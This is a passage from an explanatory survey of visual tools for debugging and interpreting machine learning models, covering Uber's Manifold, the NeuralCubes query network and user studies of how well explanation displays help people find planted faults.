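Suppose we count only two words, "old" and "night". In the selected excerpts, 60% of the occurrences are "old" and 40% are "night". In class X the shares are 50% and 50%, and in class Y they are 20% and 80%. The divergence from X is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. The divergence from Y is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. Identical shares would give a divergence of zero, and a larger value means a greater difference, so the selected excerpts are much more like X than Y.

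In their text study, Zhang and colleagues treat a high divergence as a sign of similarity. They say that an area chart above each column encodes the divergence, and conclude that the selected excerpts most resemble Poe's because Poe's area is the largest. In their second study, they correctly treat a low divergence as a sign that two groups are alike. The instructions for the public version of Manifold, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, also call divergence a measure of difference. Perhaps the prototype plotted some measure of similarity and the paper misnamed it. The conclusion about Poe has other support, because he wrote most of the selected excerpts, but a user who took the description literally would pick the least similar class.

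The divergence also depends on which group comes first. Swapping the selected excerpts and class Y in the example changes the divergence from 0.38 to 0.33. If a word occurs in the first group but never in the second, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Most short phrases are rare, so this would happen constantly with them unless the program adds a small amount to every count.

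### Twelve models and the word "old"

For the text study, a data scientist trained 12 models on the horror excerpts, which came from a public Kaggle competition. Zhang and colleagues used public data in both studies because Uber's own was sensitive. They compared the models by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the true author. Lower scores are better. The best model scored 0.479, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 62% for the true author, and the next best scored 0.489, or about 61%. One of the neural networks scored 1.174, which is worse than the 1.099 it would have scored by giving each of the three authors equal probability every time.

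The best model was a recurrent neural network that processes each excerpt forwards and backwards. The other, naive Bayes, is much simpler and counts words, treating each one as separate evidence. The plots showed that naive Bayes gave higher scores on excerpts that both models got right. It can still have the worse log loss if it also gives its wrong answers scores that are too high.

The plots also showed that each of the two models beat the other on a similar number of excerpts. The data scientist concluded that combining them might improve the results, whereas three weaker models had little to add to naive Bayes. That sounds reasonable for two such different methods, but Zhang and colleagues don't report combining them.

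Next she selected the excerpts that the recurrent network wrongly attributed to Lovecraft with a high score and that naive Bayes classified correctly. Most were by Poe. The most frequent word in the selected excerpts was "old", which was also very common in Lovecraft's own. She thought "old" was a misleading feature, typical of Lovecraft but no help in telling the three authors apart, and considered removing it or reducing its weight.

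The evidence for this is thin. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues say that "old" was less frequent in the other two authors' excerpts. If so, the word helps distinguish Lovecraft's excerpts from theirs. For example, if it appeared in 20% of his excerpts and 10% of the others, seeing it should double the odds that Lovecraft wrote the excerpt. A model that ignored the word would avoid some of these errors and probably make others.

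The naive Bayes results cast more doubt on the explanation. That model also counted "old", yet it got every selected excerpt right. The word alone can't account for the recurrent network's errors, since something else in the text outweighed it for the simpler model. An easy check, requiring no access to the inside of the network, would have been to delete "old" from the selected excerpts, rerun them and see whether the answers changed. Zhang and colleagues report neither this test nor a retrained model, so the example stops at the explanation phase.

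### Predicting bike rentals

The second study does reach refinement. Its data, also from a Kaggle competition, are hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The models predict the number of rentals from the time, season, weather, temperature, humidity and wind speed. The competition measured error on a logarithmic scale, which Du, He and Zhechev, in *Forecasting Bike Rental Demand*, give as

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\ln(p_i+1)-\ln(a_i+1)\bigr)^2}$$

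where $p_i$ is the predicted number and $a_i$ the actual one.

The user trained five standard models with their default settings. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of 0.364, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, had an error of 0.357. The other three models had errors between 0.731 and 1.159. On the residual plot for the best two, the points spread furthest into the lower left, so both models tended to predict too few rentals.

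She then selected one group of hours for which both models predicted too much and another for which both predicted too little. Divergence between the groups was relatively high for hour of the day, temperature and wind speed, and low for month, season and weather. For each feature whose divergence was above a threshold, she built an "encoder" that replaces the feature's value with the difference between the two groups at that value. The encoder for the hour turned 17:00 into 103, 2:00 into 94, 22:00 into −60 and 6:00 into −69. With the encoders' outputs as extra inputs, a combined model reached an error of 0.341, 4.5% lower than 0.357.

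The plot shows residuals, but the competition score uses differences between logarithms. If people rent 599 bikes and a model predicts 499, the residual is −100, but the difference of logarithms is only 0.18. If they rent 8 and the model predicts 2, the residual is −6 and the difference of logarithms is 1.10. The first point is far from the plot's origin and the second is close to it, but the second adds much more to the error the competition scores. In *Learning to Predict Demand in a Transport-Resource Sharing Task*, a thesis on the same competition, Kang (2015) also found that the score gives too much weight to errors in off-peak hours. A plot of differences between logarithms would have shown the user which cases mattered for the score.

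### Does the lower error come from the new features?

Unlike gradient boosting, the final model has the new features and combines several models. Combining models often lowers the error by itself. Zhang and colleagues list no result for the same combination without the new features, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.016 improvement comes from those features. They also ran gradient boosting with its default settings, and some tuning might have improved it by as much.

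The improvement may also reflect fitting to the selected cases. The hour was already an input, so the encoder adds only information about past errors, and calculating those errors requires the correct answers. If the encoders were built from the same cases used for the final score, the model's inputs already contained information about the answers.

The competition withheld the true counts for its test set, as Du and colleagues explain, so the user could have calculated residuals only for the labelled data. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the 0.341 comes from the labelled data or the test set, and errors on the two can differ by more than the gain. Du and colleagues' random forest had an error of 0.503 on held-back parts of the labelled data and 0.547 on the test set. Kang found that changes that lowered the error on held-back data didn't always lower it on the test set, possibly because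 of overfitting and because the test set wasn't a random sample. It covered the last days of each month, while the labelled data covered the first 19.

The hour encoder has only 24 values for thousands of cases, which limits how much it could have memorised. Encoders for temperature and wind speed can pick up more chance patterns in the data. A stricter test would train the models on one part of the labelled data, select cases and build encoders on another, and measure the error on a third. It would also compare the encoders with ones built from two randomly chosen groups.

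### Features that only accompany the errors

Even if the gain is real, a high divergence doesn't show that a feature causes the errors. Suppose the models predict too much at 17:00 and too little at 6:00, whatever the temperature. Afternoons are warmer than early mornings, so temperature will have a high divergence between the overestimated and underestimated groups without causing any of the errors. This could well have happened here, since Du and colleagues found that the hour was by far the most important variable for predicting rentals and the weather had only a small effect. Comparing the groups' temperatures within a single hour would help to separate the effect of temperature from that of the hour.

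Features with many values also tend to have higher divergence by chance. If we draw two groups of 1,000 cases from the same data, the expected divergence is about 0.023 for a feature with 24 values and 0.001 for a feature with two. Hour, temperature and wind speed all have many values, while season and weather have four each. Chance therefore biases the raw ranking toward features with many values, but it can't fully explain the ranking, because month has 12 values and still ranked low.

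The opposite mistake is also possible because Manifold compares features one at a time. A model might fail on warm weekends and cold weekdays but do well on cold weekends and warm weekdays. If the four kinds of day are equally common, the failures and successes include the same number of warm days and the same number of weekend days. The divergence for each feature is then zero, even though the two features together identify every failure. Tzeng and Ma's parallel coordinates had the same limitation.

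### A score for how well two models complement each other

People combine models in the hope that one will be right where another is wrong. Zhang and colleagues propose a score for this, based on the number of points N in each quadrant, which they count anticlockwise from the upper right:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N(Q_2)+N(Q_4)-N(Q_1)-N(Q_3)}{N(Q_1)+N(Q_2)+N(Q_3)+N(Q_4)}$$

In a two-class task with 100 cases, 30 might fall in the upper right of the scatterplot, 55 in the lower left, 9 in the upper left and 6 in the lower right. The two models would then disagree on 9 + 6 = 15 cases and agree on 30 + 55 = 85, so the score would be (15 − 85)/100 = −0.70. It would be −1 if they always agreed and 1 if they always disagreed. A table of these scores, with one coloured cell for each pair of models, could cover many more models than a table of scatterplots.

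But the formula ignores which model is right. The score is −0.70 if model A is right on all 15 disputed cases, even though adding B can't help then. It is also −0.70 if A is right on eight and B on seven, where a perfect method of choosing between them would get seven more cases right than A alone. A model that tosses a coin disagrees with any other about half the time, so it scores near 0 and looks more useful to combine with A than B does. With more than two classes, the formula also counts cases like excerpt 3 as agreement. Counting the cases that only A gets right and those that only B gets right would be more useful, and Manifold already has the answers needed to do this.

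### What ten practitioners thought

Zhang and colleagues interviewed ten people at the company: two AI researchers who worked on text, three data scientists and five engineers from the machine learning platform. They had been involved in the project and had used Manifold in their own work. They said they usually start debugging with the cases where a model does worst. The common measures describe one model at a time, so with even four or five models they had to examine each separately and then combine the results. They also had no guide to choosing a cutoff when selecting cases by score.

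All of them agreed that plotting two models against each other helped them find suspicious cases faster. One data scientist liked being able to "use different models as different lenses to examine data". They also valued ending up with features, because they can act on features.

Two data scientists were confused at first by the negative half of the axes, where scores looked like negative probabilities. The designers tried giving each quadrant its own origin at its lower left corner, so that no scores were negative. Several users found it harder to select cases across neighbouring quadrants in this version, and the designers kept it only as an option. The two data scientists who had been confused came to prefer the original.

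The designers also considered plotting three models at once in a triangle. This required scaling each case's three scores to add up to 1, which put a case with three scores of 0.9 in the same place as a case with three scores of 0.3. A three-dimensional plot was even harder to read, so they chose to plot models in pairs.

These interviews explain Manifold's design. They are weaker evidence that it works, since Zhang and colleagues didn't time anyone or compare Manifold with another tool, and the people who praised it helped make it.

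### Automatic groups after all

Zhang and colleagues argued against letting a program group the cases automatically by how well each model did on them. Users couldn't always understand why the program had put certain cases together, especially when neither model was clearly better in a group. This also made the groups hard to use for combining models. In early trials, encoders built from small groups tended to overfit the training data. Zhang and colleagues left open the possibility of a program that suggests groups for a person to adjust.

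The version that Uber's teams received does group cases automatically. It launched in August 2018, according to *Manifold* (Li, 2019), an article on the company's engineering blog. It calculates each model's error on each case and groups the cases by these errors using k-means, a standard method that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. If two models have errors of (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1), (2.0, 0.3) and (1.8, 0.4) on four cases, two clusters would separate the first two cases, which both models handle well, from the last two, which only the second model handles well. The user can change the number of clusters.

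This version replaces the scatterplots with a curve for each model in each cluster, showing how that model's errors are distributed. Li explains that individual points were too crowded to reveal patterns, and that a chart with fewer shapes has room for more than two models. The user then selects clusters and compares their features, as before.

Manifold's public instructions advise using whichever model does better on a cluster for that part of the data. This works only if the features can predict which cluster a new case will fall into. Manifold assigns cases to clusters by their errors, and it can't calculate a case's error without the right answer, which isn't yet known when choosing a model.

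In one of two uses Li describes at the company, the Uber Eats team had added features to a model that predicts delivery times, and its overall performance hardly changed. Manifold divided the test cases into four clusters. The new model was slightly better in the cluster where the original model did worst, and no better in the other three. Li concludes that the features were valuable because they helped with the hardest cases. They may have helped, but Manifold built the clusters from the two models' errors on these same cases. Chance differences between the models could influence which cases it grouped together, and chance might also produce a slight advantage in one of four clusters. Repeating the comparison on new orders would show whether the advantage lasts.

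The other example comes from Uber's safety team, whose model flags trips that might lead to a safety incident. To learn why the model missed some of these trips, the team took those that should have been flagged and compared the ones it caught with the ones it missed. The missed trips had low values in several features, and so did most of the trips that were rightly not flagged. The team concluded that the model relied too heavily on these features, and considered adding new ones or training a separate model for trips with low values.

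Almost any working model would show this pattern, because the risky trips it misses are the ones that resemble safe trips in the features it uses. The comparison usefully identifies those features, but it doesn't show that the model gives them too much weight. If risky and safe trips overlap in those features, reducing their weight would only produce more false alarms. Looking for new features makes sense either way. Li doesn't report whether either change reduced the number of missed trips.

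### The public release and its present state

Uber made Manifold available to anyone in January 2020, as Li (2020) announced in *Open Sourcing Manifold, a Visual Debugging Tool for Machine Learning*. According to the announcement, the first public version handled regression and two-class classification. It could show features on a map, ran inside the notebooks where many data scientists write code, and let users select cases by their features or errors as well as by cluster. The instructions recommend using 10,000 to 15,000 cases and randomly sampling larger datasets.

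The project is still available but shows little recent activity. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 83 open issues and a last code update that February, and the project was still labeled stable. Ecosyste.ms' record of the JavaScript package, *@mlvis/manifold*, dates the latest release to about six years ago and shows 51 downloads in a month. The download count excludes people who use the Python version or their own copy.

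Wang, Wang and Chen list Manifold in the first generation of Uber's platform, from 2016 to 2019, but don't name it among the tools of the second, though they don't say that Uber stopped using it. By the second generation, Uber's needs had changed because more than 60% of its most important projects used deep learning.

Newer tools at Uber do look inside the models. In October 2025, Uber described how its engineers explain deep networks with integrated gradients, a method that moves the input step by step from a neutral starting point to its real value and adds up the network's gradients along the way. The engineers had to change how the platform stores models because the usual format gave no access to gradients. Uber's *Under the Hood* (2026) adds input shuffling, which works for any model, and a method for decision trees.

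All three estimate how much a model's output or accuracy depends on each input, which a comparison of feature distributions can't do. Uber's engineers also tested integrated gradients by perturbing the inputs it ranked highest. Performance fell further than when they perturbed the inputs ranked highest by several other methods.

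## How NeuralCubes uses a network to answer and display data queries

Manifold and the earlier tools help people examine models built for some other job, such as classifying pictures or playing Breakout. In *NeuralCubes*, Wang, Cashman and colleagues (2021) instead trained a new network to replace the database behind an interactive display, so that people can explore millions of records in a web browser without a connection to a server. (This is Zhe Wang, not the Wang who led the work on DQNViz.) NeuralCubes relates to interpretability because it displays part of the trained network as a map, which Wang and colleagues say can reveal patterns in the data.

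### Data cubes and aggregate queries

Suppose a table has 12 million rows, each recording the month, day of the week, hour and pickup location of a taxi trip in New York. An aggregate query summarises many rows as one number, such as the number of trips that began between 5 and 8 pm on Fridays. To draw a chart of trips by hour, a program sends a "group by" query, which sorts the rows into 24 groups and returns a count for each. If the user switches from Fridays to Sundays, all 24 counts change. Scanning every row after each change would make the display too slow to explore.

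Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues (1997), in *Data Cube*, proposed a single operation that calculates the totals for every combination of values, including "all". With two attributes and some invented numbers, the result looks like this:

| | Morning | Evening | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Sunday | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 40 | 70 | 110 |

A third attribute, such as the pickup area, turns the table into a cube, and each further attribute adds another dimension. Looking up a number is fast, but the cube grows quickly. The taxi display in NeuralCubes has 12 months, 7 days, 24 hours and a map of 20 by 20 squares, which makes 806,400 combinations even without the "all" entries. The flight display adds 10 airlines and 14 levels of delay, for about 113 million.

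### From a selection to a count

Wang and colleagues treat answering a query as a task a network can learn from examples. They write each selection as a many-hot vector, a row of digits with a 1 for every selected value and a 0 for every other value. The hours from 17 to 19 become 24 digits with three 1s, and Friday becomes 0000100. If the user hasn't restricted an attribute, all its digits are 1. A rectangle on the map needs 20 digits for its columns and 20 for its rows, and the whole taxi query has 83 digits.

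A separate small stack of layers turns each attribute's digits into an embedding, a short list of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. The taxi network has four embeddings of 20 numbers each. It joins them into one list of 80, passes this through a layer of 220 neurons and outputs a single number, the predicted count. To draw the chart by hour, the program sends the network 24 queries, each with a single hour selected. In an exact cube, the 24 counts would add up to the count for the whole day, but the network's predictions are not guaranteed to do so.

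The embeddings also feed a second branch, which uses an autoencoder to draw the map. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Here that layer has two neurons, so the first half of the autoencoder (the encoder) turns each selection into two numbers, which the program uses as a position on a plane. The second half (the decoder) is trained to recover the original digits from that position. Each attribute has its own autoencoder and therefore its own map.

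Training adjusts both branches together to reduce a combined loss:

$$L = \lambda_1\,|f(Q)-DB(Q)| + \lambda_2\,\bigl(f(Q)-DB(Q)\bigr)^2 + \lambda_3\,L_{ae}$$

Here $f(Q)$ is the network's answer to the query and $DB(Q)$ is the database's. The first term is the size of the error. The second is its square, which punishes large errors far more: missing by 10 trips adds 100, and missing by 1,000 adds a million. On its own, the squared error would let a few queries with huge counts dominate the training. The last term measures how badly the decoder reproduces the digits:

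$$L_{ae} = -\sum_j \bigl[r_j \ln \hat{r}_j + (1-r_j)\ln(1-\hat{r}_j)\bigr]$$

where $r_j$ is a digit of the selection and $\hat{r}_j$ is the decoder's version of it, between 0 and 1. If the digit is 1, an output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and an output of 0.1 adds 2.3.

The three λs are the weights on the terms. For the full taxi data they are 10, 0 and 1, so the squared error is not counted. Wang and colleagues say the autoencoder also improves the predictions, because it makes the network less likely to memorise noise. But they gave it a weight of 1 in every network they describe, so readers can't check this claim.

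The training examples pair simulated user queries with correct answers from the database. For each attribute, the program picks the length of a range at random and then a starting point. A selection of all 24 hours therefore comes up once in 24 times, although it is only one of 300 possible ranges. Including full ranges this often suits a display in which people leave most attributes unrestricted. The taxi network trained on 30,000 of about 29 billion possible combinations of ranges.

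### How accurate the answers are

| Data | Records | Raw size | Network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | 12 million | 1.8 GB | 798 KB | 0.97% |
| Flights, count | 5 million | 204 MB | 1.2 MB | 3.11% |
| Flights, average delay | 5 million | 204 MB | 1.2 MB | 6.58% |
| Check-ins, New York | 79,000 | 3.1 MB | 703 KB | 4.25% |
| Check-ins, Austin | 22,000 | 0.8 MB | 703 KB | 3.88% |
| Synthetic data | 100,000 | 3.9 MB | 135 KB | 2.64% |

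(The check-ins come from Brightkite, a social network where users reported where they were.) The errors are for 1,000 random selections that the network hadn't trained on, and the measure is relative absolute error:

$$\text{RAE} = 100\% \times \frac{\sum_i |p_i - a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i - m|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the network's answer to query $i$, $a_i$ is the right answer, and $m$ is the average of all the right answers. Answering every query with $m$ would give an error of 100%.

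Individual counts can be off by much more than 1% even when the RAE is 0.97%. Suppose the right answers to four queries are 10, 90, 900 and 9,000, and the network gives 30, 100, 880 and 9,050. Its errors add up to 100, and the right answers' distances from their average add up to 13,000, so the RAE is 0.77%. Yet the first bar would be three times its proper height. Wang and colleagues chose RAE because people judge the bars of a chart by their ratios, but that is a reason to measure each bar's error relative to its own height, which RAE doesn't do.

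The figure for flight delays may also overstate the network's accuracy, because the network's inputs include the delay itself, in 15-minute steps. When a query asks for the average delay of flights that were 15 to 30 minutes late, the answer has to be between 15 and 30. Such queries are easy, and they also spread out the correct answers, which makes the denominator larger.

In tests on the smallest taxi dataset, of 12,000 trips, the error fell as the network grew, from 5.18% at 113 KB to 4.03% at 220 KB, 3.70% at 798 KB and 3.10% at 1.7 MB. With the 798 KB network, doubling the training selections from 15,000 to 30,000 cut the error from 6.85% to 3.70%, but doubling them again only cut it to 3.47%. Errors on the training queries were nearly as high as on the test queries in all these tests, so overfitting did not explain the error.

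The number of trips mattered more. With the same 798 KB network, the error fell from 3.70% for 12,000 trips to 2.04%, 1.35% and 0.97% as the dataset grew tenfold each time. Wang and colleagues suspected that larger datasets contain less noise. In *NeuroSketch*, Zeighami, Shahabi and Sharan (2022) later made a similar idea precise for networks that answer queries like these. They treat the records as a random sample and split the error into a part that a larger network can reduce and a part that only more records can reduce. In a small sample, the counts depend on where individual records happen to fall, so the network has to memorise these chance variations, whereas with a large sample it can learn the smooth underlying pattern.

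Two people also tried the displays, and the networks had lower error on their queries than on the random ones, at 0.63% for the taxi data and 1.39% for the New York check-ins. Wang and colleagues suggest that people explore only some of the possible selections. A preference for broad selections with large counts may partly explain the lower error, but the paper doesn't describe what the two people selected.

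### No guaranteed limit on the error

Users can't tell from these averages how wrong a particular bar might be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can't offer strict error bounds, and argue that this matters little in a chart as long as the trends are right. That is reasonable for a first look at the data, but people also explore data to find exceptions, such as a street that is busy only at 4 am. Those are the details an approximation based on smooth patterns is most likely to lose.

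The mathematical bound for NeuroSketch proves only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it. In *Towards Establishing Guaranteed Error for Learned Database Operations*, Zeighami and Shahabi (2024) calculated how large a model must be to guarantee that, for any dataset, no count is wrong by more than a fixed number of records. They found that the required size grows with the data.

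This is consistent with the taxi results, where a network of constant size had a lower relative error on more data, because its error measured in trips still grew. The largest dataset has a thousand times as many trips as the smallest, so its counts are about a thousand times as large, while the relative error is about a quarter as large. A typical error therefore grew roughly 260-fold.

### Is the network small?

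Most of the compression from 1.8 GB to 798 KB comes from binning the trips. Once a program has sorted them into months, days, hours and map squares, it can discard the individual records and keep 806,400 counts.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A learning-based approach for efficient visualization construction*, argue that the fair comparison for such a network is a summed-area table, which gives exact answers. Each entry holds the total from the start of the data up to that point. To count the trips between 17:00 and 20:00, the program subtracts the total up to 17:00 from the total up to 20:00. A taxi query has five ranges (month, day, hour, and the two sides of the map rectangle), so it needs at most 32 entries. The table would need no training, and at four bytes per entry it would take 3.2 MB, which a browser could load easily.

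Wang and colleagues compared the network with Nanocubes, an exact data cube for maps and time, which needed 2 MB for the same taxi data. The network is less than half that size, but it took about four hours to train, and the exact cube is already small enough to send to a browser. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the speed of the two. For Austin, the network takes up nearly as much space as the raw records.

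The network's advantage is clearer with the flight data. It takes 1.2 MB, whereas a full table with 113 million entries would take about 450 MB. Most of those entries would be zero, though, and a clever structure could leave them out. Wang and colleagues didn't build an exact cube for the flights, so the most interesting comparison is missing. Training also took about 22 hours and would have to be repeated to include new records.

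### The loops for New York and Austin

The map for an attribute has a point for every possible range. The hour map, for example, has 300 points. A larger point means a higher count, and the colour shows how many values the range includes. The map and the charts are linked, so selecting March in the bar chart highlights the points for March and the other single months on the month map. Selecting a group of points shows which months they cover.

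If the user moves a time range of fixed length through the day (0–5, 1–6, 2–7 and so on), the points for the New York check-ins form a loop. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned that hours repeat in a cycle. The loop for Austin has a large opening, which they suggest reflects a difference in lifestyle, since people are active all night in New York but go to bed in Austin. The opening appeared every time they retrained the network, although the map was sometimes rotated or stretched.

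The repeated training is good evidence that the opening isn't an accident of the random starting weights, but it doesn't show what the opening means. The training examples included no ranges that cross midnight, because the program that made them only chose ranges within a single day. The network therefore treats the hours as a row with midnight at both ends.

A row like this can produce an open loop even without any effect from night life. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied a projection of votes in the US House of Representatives in which each party formed a horseshoe-shaped curve. They proved that such curves arise when items have a simple order, such as political left to right, and the method has accurate distances only between close neighbours.

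The many-hot digits have this property. Two six-hour ranges that start an hour apart differ in two digits. Ranges that start six hours apart differ in 12, and so do ranges that start 15 hours apart, because all ranges that don't overlap are equally different. The proof is about multidimensional scaling, not autoencoders, so it isn't conclusive here. But it suggests that a broken loop like Austin's may be the default, and that New York's closed loop needs explaining.

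The difference between the cities could still come from their nights, or from the amount of data, since New York has more than three times as many check-ins. Training on a random sample of 22,000 New York check-ins would test the effect of the amount of data. Starting the day at noon would test the effect of the order. The opening should stay at night if it reflects quiet nights, but move to noon if it reflects the ends of the row. Wang and colleagues don't report running either test.

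Two bar charts of check-ins by hour, scaled to the same height, would answer the question about night life more directly. They would show how far activity drops in each city, when it drops and when it picks up again. The loop shows none of these numbers, and a user would need a bar chart anyway to interpret the opening.

The map could in principle show more than the bar chart. The network uses the embedding for the hour to help predict counts for particular days and places, so two hours with equally tall bars might be far apart on the map because people go to different places at those times. The paper says the maps may contain information that the histograms don't show directly, but the loops are its only example. Nobody tested whether users learn anything from a map; the two people who tried the displays supplied queries for measuring the error.

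The map also explains little about the network. A side branch produces its two coordinates, and the network doesn't use them to answer queries. This branch shares only the layers up to the embedding with the branch that answers queries. Judging from the layer sizes in the paper, about 45% of the taxi network's weights serve only the map. The map wouldn't help someone find out why the network gave a wrong count for Friday evening. CNNVis at least draws the neurons that produce the classifier's answer.

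### From guiding users to saving memory

The purpose of the project changed between its first version and its publication. The first version, *NNCubes* (Wang, 2018), presents the main problem as existing displays' inability to suggest interesting queries rather than only answer the user's. Its two remedies are the maps and a search for selections that would produce a result the user specifies. A network makes this search possible because one can calculate how a small change in each input would change the answer, as back-propagation does for the weights. A user could ask, for example, which hours and areas have about 5,000 trips.

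The 2021 paper mentions searching for selections that lead to a chosen result only as future work. Wang and colleagues say that the main value is speed and a small memory footprint. The paper still includes the maps, but they are secondary. It's a pity, because an exact table can compete with the network on memory, but an ordinary data cube doesn't offer this kind of search.

Two later systems use networks to answer queries but leave out the maps. One of them, NeuroSketch, divides the possible queries into regions, merges the regions that look easy and trains a small network for each region that remains. These networks take in a query and output an answer, without an autoencoder. In tests by Zeighami and colleagues, NeuroSketch was more accurate and far faster than two earlier learned systems. The researchers suggest using the network for queries about large ranges and the database for small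 ones, where the network is less reliable.

The Learned Visualization Index, by Sun and colleagues, is closer to NeuralCubes because it also drives interactive charts. It predicts the height of each bar in pixels. If a bar can be at most 200 pixels tall and the largest count is 700,000, an error of up to 3,500 makes no visible difference, so the network doesn't need to be more accurate than that. For a chart of check-ins by day of the week, the researchers trained a network for each of the seven bars on all 64,800 map rectangles that start from one corner. They checked every one of these rectangles, and all the answers were within the allowed error. For a rectangle elsewhere on the map, the index has to add and subtract four such answers, and their errors can add up.

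The seven networks together take 532 KB, just under half the size of the exact summed-area table. The system's networks were generally between a twentieth and a half the size of such tables, but they saved no space for the simplest charts.

A database can also produce approximate displays without a neural network. *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* (2025) describes one that divides the plotting area into boxes, each with fairly evenly spread data, and stores only a summary of these boxes. To draw a scatterplot, it places random points within the boxes so that a viewer shouldn't be able to tell the result from a plot of the real records.

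## What the systems share, where they differ, and whether they help users

NeuralCubes is for exploring data, while the other main systems are for understanding or improving a model. This table compares what each system uses and the results.

| System | What it reads | What it displays | Who used it | What they changed | How they tested the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzeng and Ma's displays | Weights, activations, outputs | Network diagram, parallel coordinates, coloured scan | The two authors | Removed four hidden nodes; left out some inputs | Compared outputs and training errors |
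| Rauber and colleagues' maps | Activations | Maps of images and of neurons | The authors | Replaced pixels with gradient magnitudes | Retrained two networks; accuracy rose by 3.96 and 0.65 points |
| CNNVis | Activations, weights, weight changes | Diagram of grouped neurons | Deep learning experts, some of them co-authors | Added batch normalization; switched to leaky ReLU | Retrained, with five runs per version for leaky ReLU |
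| DQNViz | Moves, rewards, screens, value estimates, filter activations | Charts, paddle curves, videos, saliency maps | Experts involved in building it | Made random moves only when the agent was stuck | Ten runs against two fixed random rates |
| DRLViz | Memory values, action probabilities | Grid of memory over time, map, video | Three experts, one of them a collaborator on the design | Set most memory elements to zero | 100 games, with no random choice of elements for comparison |
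| Manifold | Inputs and outputs | Scatterplots for pairs of models, feature comparisons | Ten practitioners involved in the project | Added features based on past errors and combined models | Error fell from 0.357 to 0.341, but either change could be the cause |
| NeuralCubes | Its own network's answers to queries | Charts of data, maps of selections | Two people | Nothing | Measured only the accuracy of the answers |

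The last column contains tests of models. None of these studies tested the display itself by giving the same task to people who didn't have it.

### From an overview to a change

People used all of these systems except NeuralCubes in much the same way. They started with an overview, selected something odd, looked at it in detail, guessed at a cause and changed the model. This process led to the final rule for getting DQNViz's agent out of loops.

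Many visual analytics projects stop before users act on what they learn. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 184 papers from the main visualization conference. In 60.3% of them, users took concrete action with the tool, most often adjusting hyperparameters (settings that a person chooses before training). In another 12.5%, they acted outside the tool, for example by writing code. The remaining papers only suggested possible actions (12%) or reported none (15.2%).

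The systems differ most in how much of the model's internal workings they show. CNNVis showed neurons stuck at zero, and an expert who knows how ReLU works can use that to find a remedy. But its diagram depends on convolutional layers, so it can't be used for a decision tree. Manifold works for both kinds of model. It can show which cases a model gets wrong and which features those cases share, but the user has to work out why the model fails.

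A good fix doesn't always require looking inside the network, though. The loop rule needed only recorded moves and videos, which anyone could collect from a Breakout agent of any design. DQNViz also shows images of the filters inside the network, but these led to no reported change.

### Planted faults that data scientists missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested displays directly in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) by planting faults and counting who found them. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a user can see the whole model as a set of curves. The other five had charts from SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

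The researchers had tampered with the data by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. One participant looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names. Participants recognised 2.5 of the six issues on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

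Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it just as ready for use. At most 5.6% of participants could accurately explain the score axis on any chart, and about half misunderstood it completely. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use.

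These results come from charts of tabular data, not displays of neural networks. Every participant had one of the two tools, so the study can't show whether people would have found more faults without them. It does show that people's confidence is a poor sign of whether they have found the faults.

### Predicting a model's answers

Another test is whether people can predict what a model will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify curves. Each curve was a random line of 200 points with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added somewhere. The random line had peaks and valleys of its own, so a heatmap marked the part that mattered, but it didn't show whether that part was a peak or a valley.

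Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Each of four groups saw the heatmap shifted by a different amount, so that it covered all or only some of the correct region. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Heatmap's overlap with the right region | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
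| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop from 100% to 70% overlap is fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance. It is more surprising that perfect heatmaps helped so little. Some people who had them predicted very well, but others did no better than guessing, and most couldn't name a rule as simple as "peak or valley". People's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only in the group with perfect heatmaps, and users of real saliency maps can't tell whether theirs are perfect.

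This experiment used no real AI, because the researchers needed to know the right explanation exactly. It also had no group without a heatmap. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments that included such a group. People studied images along with an image classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to other images. During the study phase, one group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw maps of visually striking areas unrelated to the classifier, to check whether any map at all makes people pay closer attention. The unrelated maps made people's predictions worse than having no map. If guided backpropagation mostly marks edges, as its critics argue, its images could do similar harm.

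A small study with experts had a more encouraging but uncertain result. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts working with a model were right 81.7% of the time when they had saliency maps as well as other explanations, and 75% without the maps. The p-value was 0.09, even with a one-sided test for improvement.

### A chart of a chatbot's personality
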